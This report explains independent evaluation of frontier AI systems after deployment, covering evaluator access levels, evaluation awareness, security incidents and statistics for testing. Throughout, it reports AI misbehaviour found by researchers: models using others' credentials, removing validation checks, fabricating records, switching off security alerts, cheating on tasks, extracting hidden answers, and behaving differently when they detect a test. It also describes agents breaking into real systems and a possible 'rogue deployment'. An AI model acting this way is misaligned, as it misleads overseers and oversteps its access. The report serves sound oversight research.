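# Independent evaluation of frontier AI systems after deployment

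## What evaluation after deployment is, and why testing before release is not enough

In independent evaluation after deployment, people outside the company that built an AI system assess it while it is in use. This report covers frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build and sell. These companies test a new system before release, and sometimes invite outsiders to test it too. The results help them decide whether to release it, but provide much less information about what happens afterwards, when the developer keeps altering the system, customers connect it to their own data, and the developer's staff work with versions that the public never sees.

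### The main terms

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a company's software, writes changes to it and runs commands with little supervision. A developer may sell the agent to businesses and also have its own engineers use it. The *model* is the trained neural network inside the agent. People use the whole *system*, which is the model together with its instructions, its tools, the filters that block some requests and the monitoring around it. A model cannot delete a customer's database until someone gives it tools and access, such as a command line and a password.

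*Deployment* means making the system available for real work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a developer's internal use as deployment, so the coding agent's deployment may begin months before its public launch. The paper defines evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. A *post-deployment evaluation* is a narrower activity, a structured assessment made while the system is in use to answer a stated question, such as how often the agent deletes files nobody asked it to delete.

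*Monitoring* is the continuous collection of signals from the running system, such as an alert each time the agent issues a delete command. The number of alerts means little until someone works out how many were mistakes and how many sessions produced them. An *audit* examines whether the developer's claims or practices meet a stated standard. For example, if the developer promises that staff read every alert within an hour, an auditor checks the records. An *incident investigation* reconstructs the causes of a particular event, as outside groups did after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

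### What release leaves open

Tests before release leave questions open for five reasons. The system changes, users bring new tasks, some failures are too rare to appear in a test, public tests don't cover internal use, and models may recognise that they are being tested.

Change is the simplest of these. Developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change their habits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that the finding lapse when those assumptions fail. For example, tests run when the coding agent could only read files would be a poor guide to a later version that can install software.

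Testers may have only a short time with even the version they do see. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

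Users also bring tasks that no tester tried. What a frontier system can do depends on its context, prompts, tools and downstream software, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, cover only a narrow sample of work. Their tasks are mostly well defined, self-contained and easy to check (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), whereas in a workplace the goal may shift halfway through and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. A benchmark's score may also not correspond to anything its users care about (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*). The coding agent could pass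 every programming test and still produce changes that take reviewers longer to check than they would have taken to write.

Rare failures may not appear until a system has been used many times. A failure that occurs in one session in 100,000 will probably not appear in a test of 1,000 sessions, but it will occur about ten times a day in a product with a million daily sessions. OpenAI acknowledged the limits of testing in a December 2026 statement, reproduced in РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, which said the company wants to know how models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test". Searching for failures deliberately is a partial remedy. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power and has them look for bad behaviour. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the agents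 found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, and fabricated records without telling the user. Because the agents look for failures deliberately, their searches can show that a failure exists but not how often it occurs in ordinary work.

Outsiders find it harder to evaluate AI systems that a company uses internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* summarises a November 2026 report by the research non-profit METR, which describes three unreleased models whose training Anthropic completed between July and October. Anthropic's staff were already using its most capable internal model in their research, but no member of the public could have tested it. The risks of internal use are real. Infobae also relates a case inside OpenAI in which an agent switched off security alerts after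 a user told it not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent had interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications.

### Evaluation awareness

The remaining difficulty is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates three things that research on the subject easily confuses: recognising a test, mentioning it in the model's reasoning, and behaving differently because of that recognition.

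There is good evidence that models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models, in several differently worded questions, whether each of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones came from a test or from real use. It measured their accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly, and their real transcripts came from public collections that may not resemble any developer's traffic.

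Models may also detect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that trains one copy of the company's Claude model to put its internal activity into words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from those words. The descriptions are judged by how closely the reconstruction matches the original activity. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, though Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. They showed such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations from users who had let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic cautions that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes contain invented details. Nobody can check them against what the model "believed", so the contrast between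 tests and real use is more informative than any single percentage.

How often models say they are being evaluated varies widely from one test to another. In an experiment on how models respond to stated preferences, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports a rate below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. In an OpenAI safety test, models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model.

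That second result comes from the most direct comparison so far between a test and real use. In a November 2026 study described by Infobae, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI matched a test of whether models respect warnings with comparable situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Performance depended on what the models thought was being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The matching was approximate and the study covered only six models, but the result is evidence against the assumption that models always perform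 better when they know they are being tested.

Testing before release sometimes makes a model look better behaved than it is in real use. After Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the model a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. An earlier experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 gives weak support to the same conclusion. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse,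 and had little effect elsewhere. Anthropic also suggested that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a misuse attempt. If so, the suppression removed a working safeguard, and the model would behave better in real use than the experiment suggests.

A safety score therefore describes behaviour under test. No standard correction can convert it into a rate for real use, because even the direction of the error varies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being evaluated that the results would not be reliable.

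This does not mean that models are hiding long-term plans. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue a goal beyond the task. Capability tests also keep much of their value, because a model that breaks into a server during a test has shown that it can. Evaluation in real use does not fully avoid the problem of models believing they are being tested. In the Codex records, models doing real work wrote that they were being evaluated in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases.

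### Who evaluates

An independent evaluator controls its own methods and conclusions and has no stake in the result. Few organisations fully meet that description. NPR reports one estimate that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and people with the necessary skills have often worked at or alongside the developers.

Governments run institutes to evaluate AI systems, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release and whose researchers also worked on EvalDetectBench. METR, the best-known non-profit evaluator, relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though developers give it free access to their models. Among commercial firms, the consultancy Accenture agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic with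 employee-like access.

Academics contribute methods as well as results. Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan drew on cases such as summarising clinical notes to work out how to evaluate AI systems in use. Journalists rarely test models at scale, but they can examine the evaluators. For example, NPR reported that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. Neither company's press release on the evaluation work had addressed this relationship.

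### Outside testing from 2023 to 2026

Early outside testing was sparse and happened mostly before release. In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A year later, it appeared not to have had special access again. In early 2024 Google DeepMind gave several outside groups some weeks with a test version of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model and let them turn its safety filters down or off. Much of the other work was red-teaming, in which a few specialists each spend perhaps ten hours trying to provoke bad behaviour.

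Government testers then took on part of the work. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. But they judged in January 2026 that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and public products. When developers gave assessors more than that, they did so under individual contracts that the public seldom saw.

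Developers gave evaluators wider access during 2026, and more of it concerned systems already in use inside the companies. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. For a separate report on the risks of AI agents inside AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence.

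The longest of these engagements ran from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR interviewed Anthropic staff and received data on the company's training, computing power and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Testing a public product could not have produced that estimate. Readers could not check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

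### From access to retest

Evaluation of a deployed system is a cycle. An evaluator gains access, measures something and reports a finding, the developer responds, and the evaluator tests again. Developers similarly test, fix and retest systems before release. After release, however, people depend on the system during the cycle, so a slow response can harm them.

Suppose the coding agent, like the one at OpenAI, sometimes switches off alerts when a user asks for quiet. An evaluator with access to session records counts how often the agent changed monitoring settings without permission, and in what share of sessions. The evaluator reports this to the developer, which might rewrite the agent's instructions or remove its ability to change those settings. The evaluator then has to repeat the original test and also check the changed system in ordinary use, because an agent that recognises the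 test may pass it but keep switching off alerts when working for customers.

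## What evaluators are allowed to see, and what each level of access can show

Each kind of access lets an evaluator check some of the developer's claims, but the evaluator has to trust the developer on the rest. The evaluator needed session records to count how often the coding agent switched off alerts. Someone with access only to the public product might have triggered the behaviour a few times but could not have determined how common it was among customers.

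### From the public interface to the company's records

Anyone with an account can send requests to a released system and read the answers. This *black-box access* is enough to test claims about what ordinary users can get from the product, such as a claim that it refuses to write malware. It is a poor way to measure the underlying model. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). An outsider who gave it hacking problems would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. Developers who opened accounts since 31 August also cannot edit what Claude has already written in a conversation. Anthropic introduced that restriction to stop competitors from copying the model, but it also prevents testers from altering the conversation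 to see how Claude would continue. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on the number of requests can leave a tester with too few attempts for a reliable estimate.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Public products may show only a summary of it, but a developer can give evaluators the raw text, which helps them tell whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it, refused, or held back. OpenAI supplied the raw reasoning when METR (2026) tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and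 more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. Results can therefore depend heavily on examining a model's attempts as well as its scores. Even with the raw reasoning, evaluators have to trust that the text reflects what drove the behaviour. If a developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the model might stop writing it down. METR was reassured that OpenAI avoids such training, but nobody can confirm this from the model's output alone.

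A developer can also switch off the filters or supply a helpful-only version. Evaluators can then test what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and compare it with the normal version to see how much the safeguards contribute. They have to trust that this version otherwise matches the one on sale. They also need to test the safeguards that customers will get. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards, after six hours of expert work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration.

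With *fine-tuning* access, evaluators can train the model further on their own examples. Safety training sometimes suppresses an ability without removing it, and fine-tuning can bring it back. Evaluators can therefore test a developer's claim that the model is unable to do something, not just trained to refuse. The test matters most when customers can also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could do the same. A positive result needs careful interpretation, since the extra training may have taught the model the ability rather than revealed it.

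Developers sometimes also let evaluators see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who collects 1,000 answers has about a 37% chance of never seeing it, but one who can read the probabilities could find it in one attempt. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning and these probabilities as *grey-box access*, between black-box and white-box.

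White-box access includes the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. In principle, evaluators can use them to check whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, even if it doesn't write this down. But the check depends on interpreting the activations correctly, which is difficult.

Documents and interviews help evaluators judge the company as well as the model. Evaluators can check whether a risk report's evidence supports its conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's February report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also drew on non-public information from an earlier review, so repeated access can build up more knowledge than a single visit would. Employees' accounts may still be unreliable. In informal polls during METR's autumn study of Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up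 to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. Anthropic's index of test results suggested that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before.

Evaluators need usage records to check claims about how often a model does something in real work. OpenAI reported that in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from its employees' work, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that OpenAI also took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model respond instead. Outsiders cannot repeat either exercise without the records, and even with them, they must trust that the developer left nothing out.

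Records can also support conclusions that evaluators could not reach from a public product alone. For its report on AI agents inside four developers, for example, METR drew on information about how staff used the internal models. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR added that tests before release cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading a company's monitoring. Establishing this would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

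### Information and time as forms of access

Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate forms of access, because neither can fully replace access to the model. A backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) is very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the full training data. Evaluators also need enough time to use what they get, since a team with one week can do little with a thousand pages of internal test results.

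The paper divides information into training data, the set-up of the deployed system, the developer's own tests, and its safety measures. A developer can disclose a little or a lot about each. The least it can disclose about its own tests is a statement about the results, without supporting detail. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, which was useful but impossible to check. A developer could also describe its methods and sample sizes, or share full reports and transcripts.

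Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three Access Levels. They offer these as one interpretation of the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice requires.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Black-box access, with raw reasoning, helpful-only versions and filters that evaluators can switch off | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds activations, other internals and direct access to the filters |
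| **Information** | Instructions given to the model, its tools, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, performance of safeguards | Adds detailed test methods and non-public settings for tools and data | Adds the contents of datasets, full internal test reports and rules on staff access |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
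| **Suggested use** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step-changes in capability, or decisions that depend on the result |

Evaluators have often received less access than even AL1 requires. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. But during a long test before release, the developer may change the model. After release, evaluators can repeat a result only if the same version remains available. Charnock and colleagues based the levels on public information, so companies may give evaluators more access in private than the paper suggests.

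The labels may not mean the same thing to everyone. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the three levels but places raw reasoning and the model's standing instructions at AL2. If a developer announced AL1 access, a reader would not know whether the evaluators had seen the model's reasoning. Until the definitions are settled, evaluators would do better to list what they received.

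### METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5

Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it through a programming interface over 10 business days, half the minimum time for AL1. METR was not paid for the work. It wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR gave the model five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

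Tests like these can partly answer the question about the model's future effect. A model that does badly on difficult research tasks is unlikely to transform a laboratory, though one that does well might still be poor at choosing which experiments to run. The tests provide much weaker evidence of whether research had already sped up, which depends on what happened inside Anthropic over the preceding months. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

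Anthropic cited the result as modest support for its own conclusion. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the company's measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination", which is a weaker claim than confirmation. Six weeks later, METR's longer study estimated that the pace had roughly doubled and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI use. The two findings do not clearly conflict, because METR's estimates were very uncertain and included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The extra time mattered as well as the internal data, because METR changed its mind several times during the longer study about what might slow future progress.

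### The case for white-box access

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the main reason evaluators give for wanting to see a model's internals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that a model able to deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless throughout an evaluation and behave differently once in use. Evaluators reading its reasoning would catch this only if the model wrote down its suspicion. Anthropic analysed its Mythos Preview model and found written signs of evaluation awareness in 0.8% of cases and signs visible only in the internals in 6.5%.

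Apollo also cites an experiment it ran with OpenAI on o3. When researchers deleted the model's reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers changed the reasoning directly, so this is good evidence that o3's belief that it was being tested affected its behaviour. It is weaker evidence for white-box access, because a developer could let evaluators edit the reasoning text without showing them any activations.

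Apollo asks for access to at least raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning, the relevant tools, and versions with fewer safeguards. Some developers can suppress a model's internal signs of evaluation awareness during their own tests, and Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. It also proposes *access parity*, under which outside evaluators would get the same access as the developer's own evaluators unless the developer could show that the outsiders did not need it. Parity is probably the most practical of these proposals, because nobody has to agree in advance on which method works best and outsiders could repeat the measurements that a developer publishes about itself.

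How much white-box access would add depends on how well researchers can interpret the model's internals. To build a *probe*, a common tool, researchers record the model's activations on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like real use, find a pattern that separates the two, and search for it in new material. The pattern may instead reflect another difference between the two sets, such as tidier formatting. Methods that put activations into words, like Anthropic's autoencoders, sometimes invent details. In *steering*, researchers weaken or strengthen a pattern and see whether behaviour changes. A change can show that the pattern matters, but steering may also disturb other things, as it may have in Anthropic's experiment on Opus 4.6.

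A sign of evaluation awareness is most convincing when steering also changes the behaviour in question. Finding no sign is much less informative, because the method may have missed it. Evaluators with fine-tuning access could measure how often their method misses something by training a known behaviour into a copy of the model and checking whether the method detects it.

The Mythos Preview figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own model. Outside researchers have more experience with openly available models, where white-box methods uncovered harmful behaviour that tests of inputs and outputs had missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

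This supports giving evaluators access to internals so that they can test and improve the methods, but a probe that finds nothing is not yet enough to certify a model as safe. Apollo overstates the problem when it says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness materially affects every black-box result. OpenAI's comparison of tests with Codex records found that awareness does not always make models behave better, and it may make little difference to some results. Apollo also has an interest in the access it recommends, since it tests models for the leading developers and would use that access itself.

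### What developers stand to lose

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot take it back. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. More limited access also carries risks. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a competitor can train a copy on answers collected through the public interface.

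Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of risk from outside access. Someone might steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, alter it, or get past its safeguards. An evaluator might expose information by accident, have a password stolen, or keep access after the work has ended. With Google's support, they developed the list through workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily come from outside evaluations, so the paper offers little evidence of how often evaluators cause these problems. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely.

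Attackers also target evaluators. In August METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, in March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A fault in the app silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key and got the key. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations produce heavy traffic and strange errors, and partly because it was not paying for the credits and so had no natural limit on spending.

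The stolen key worked only for public models. METR sorts its data into four categories by sensitivity, and this researcher had no access to the two most sensitive. The separation was less successful in May, when a bug in METR's public website for viewing test transcripts could have let a visitor reach unpublished data. The database behind the site contained some sensitive model data by mistake. At about the same time, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models were scanning METR's systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing passwords. They probed the faulty page in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. An independent security researcher reported it to METR.

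METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public pages onto separate systems and started monitoring for unusual use of its keys. It believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident. Even so, an evaluator that works with several developers may hold secrets from all of them, so a break-in could do more damage than the evaluator's small size suggests.

Outside testing can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models working in or with an outside evaluator's test environment reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations. The evaluations deliberately ran the models without their cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in the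 test environment. A helpful-only version may need stricter containment than the released version.

### Protecting both the model and the tests

Most of the available precautions come from other industries. The simplest is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and give evaluators a special interface, which can let them fine-tune the model or see selected activations. The developer can also give evaluators temporary accounts with access only to what they need, and log what they do.

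A developer can let evaluators read sensitive documents under supervision in a secure room on its premises, without taking copies away. It can also lend them managed devices, which are computers configured to block copying and unapproved connections. These measures take staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

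Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees them could train its next model on them, or adjust a filter to block exactly those requests. Scores would then improve without the system becoming safer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, whose work Charnock and colleagues cite, call for *mutual privacy*, in which the developer protects its model and the evaluator protects its tests.

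Ordinary interfaces do not keep an evaluator's questions private from the developer, because every question passes through the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to store the questions, but the evaluator has no easy way to check. A secure room can make the problem worse, because if evaluators have to run their tests on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to see everything they do.

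Protected computing offers a partial solution. A *secure enclave* is a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the tests, and only the agreed results come out. The enclave can also produce a signed record of which program ran. *Zero-knowledge proofs* let a developer prove mathematically that a particular model produced a result, without revealing the model.

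Neither technique is ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that the tools need to handle large computations more efficiently. A sealed test also would not prove that customers are using the model that was tested. To show that, the developer would have to publish a digital fingerprint of the model and demonstrate that its public service runs a model with the same fingerprint.

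Hurel and colleagues warn about accounts left open after an evaluation, since an attacker could take them over unnoticed. But an evaluator who has reported a fault in a deployed system needs to come back and check the repair. Accounts that expire after each round, with an agreement in advance to reopen them for the next, would meet both needs.

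## Testing a released system from the outside

Anyone who can buy access to a released system can test it without asking the developer. Such a test examines the product that customers get, and other people with accounts can repeat it. It measures the model and its safeguards together, because a customer account does not include a helpful-only version. Even a simple finding, such as a rise in failures since last month, takes careful design and more runs than most people expect.

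### From a claim to a score

A tester needs a specific claim, such as that a coding agent deletes files nobody asked it to delete in no more than 5% of clean-up sessions. This claim includes a task, a definition of failure and a rate, whereas "the coding agent is safe" is too vague to test. Suppose the developer makes the specific claim, and customers complain after an update that the agent has become careless. Before seeing any results, the tester should write down the claim, what will count as a failure and the number of runs. A tester who instead tries ten unrelated definitions of failure after seeing the results has about a 40% chance of finding an apparent change in at least one, even if nothing has changed.

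The tester also has to know which version of the model is answering. Many developers sell dated versions, which should stay the same, alongside a general name that always leads to the newest one. A tester studying a particular model needs the dated version, but the general name may be better for studying what most customers experience. In both cases, the tester should record the date, the agent's instructions and tools, how much reasoning it may do, and its *temperature*, which controls how random its choice of words is.

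The tester's software can also affect the score. In January METR (2026) re-measured models after changing the software for its time-horizon tests and expanding the task set from 170 to 228. Most of the changes in its estimates came from the new tasks and random variation between runs, but a small share came from the software.

Tasks should resemble the work that the claim is about. For the coding agent, the tester might draw project folders at random from a large collection, including badly organised ones, and keep some private. Jabbour and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that fits the use. In medical diagnosis, for example, evaluators might count how many patients return to hospital as well as how many diagnoses were right. Jabbour and colleagues also recommend looking at what people do with the output, since a draft that someone checks is less dangerous than an action that takes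 effect at once. In a *shadowing study*, people see and assess the system's output but do not act on it. For example, the coding agent could work on a copy of a company's project while the engineers continue with the original.

Even careful testers find it hard to make tasks realistic. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's time-horizon tasks as contrived, drawing partly on differences from real work that METR itself had listed. A computer can score all the tasks, which leaves less room for judgement. None involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalise mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That may be right, but the tasks can still show whether one model does better than another at the same kind of work.

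Because a model's output is partly random, the agent may complete a task once and fail it the next time, so each task needs several runs. In grading those runs, a program can list which files disappeared, but a person may have to decide whether "clear out the old stuff" covered last year's invoices. Two people can grade the same sample of runs separately, without knowing which version produced each one, to see how often they disagree.

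Testers often use another AI model to grade transcripts, because people cannot read thousands of them. If that grader wrongly fails 3% of good runs, a true failure rate of 5% will look like almost 8%. Changing the grader between two tests could therefore make the failure rate appear to rise when the system has not changed. Testers should keep the old transcripts and have the same grader mark both sets together.

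### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the tester wants to know whether the failure rate has risen from 5% to 8%. Two numbers need fixing in advance. One is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, which researchers usually set at 5%. The other is the test's *power*, the chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and 80% is a common choice. The standard approximation for the number of runs in each period is:

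n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term describes how much the two failure rates would vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference between the two rates, which is why detecting a small change takes so many runs. The tester needs about 1,055 runs before the update and the same number after it.

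With only 200 runs in each period, the tester would expect about 10 failures in the first period and 16 in the second. The test would detect this rise less than a quarter of the time, so a finding of "no significant change" would be weak evidence that the failure rate had stayed the same. Rarer failures require far more runs, roughly 23,500 in each period to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. Few outsiders could afford that many if each run is a long coding session.

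The formula assumes that every run is independent, but ten runs on one project folder are not, because a confusing folder may make the agent fail every time. Using the same folders in both periods makes the comparison fairer, but if the tester has only 20 folders, the result may not hold for other projects. Adding new tasks is usually better than repeating old ones.

The tester should then report the uncertainty along with the rates. If the agent failed in 53 of 1,055 runs before the update and 84 of 1,055 after it, the rise is 2.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 5.0. This is good evidence that the agent got worse on these tasks, but weak evidence of how much. The interval covers only random variation, not errors from unrepresentative folders or a bad grader.

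Headlines often leave out the confidence interval. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, and many people took this as a sign of accelerating progress. Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR's January task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, twice as many as before, but still too few to find that limit.

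### Detecting a silent change of model

A rise in failures may mean that the provider has changed the model. Early attempts to detect such changes compared scores on fixed questions. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They reported that the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of its programs that ran without edits had fallen from 52% to 10%.

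Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had confused behaviour with capability. The prime test used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The March version mostly answered "yes" and the June version mostly answered "no". Many of the June version's programs failed only because the model had added formatting marks around the code. In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues added numbers that were not prime and found that accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. The model's behaviour had clearly changed, which was a problem for anyone whose software depended on it, but the study gave much less reason to think that the model had lost an ability.

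*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method for testing whether two sets of answers to the same prompts could have come from the same model with the same settings. One set comes from a reference, such as a copy of the model that the tester runs, and the other comes from the service. The method does not measure the quality of the answers.

The method compares answers in pairs and counts the positions at which they contain the same *token*, a word or part of a word. The distance between the two sets is:

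distance = average match within the reference set + average match within the service's set − 2 × average match between the sets

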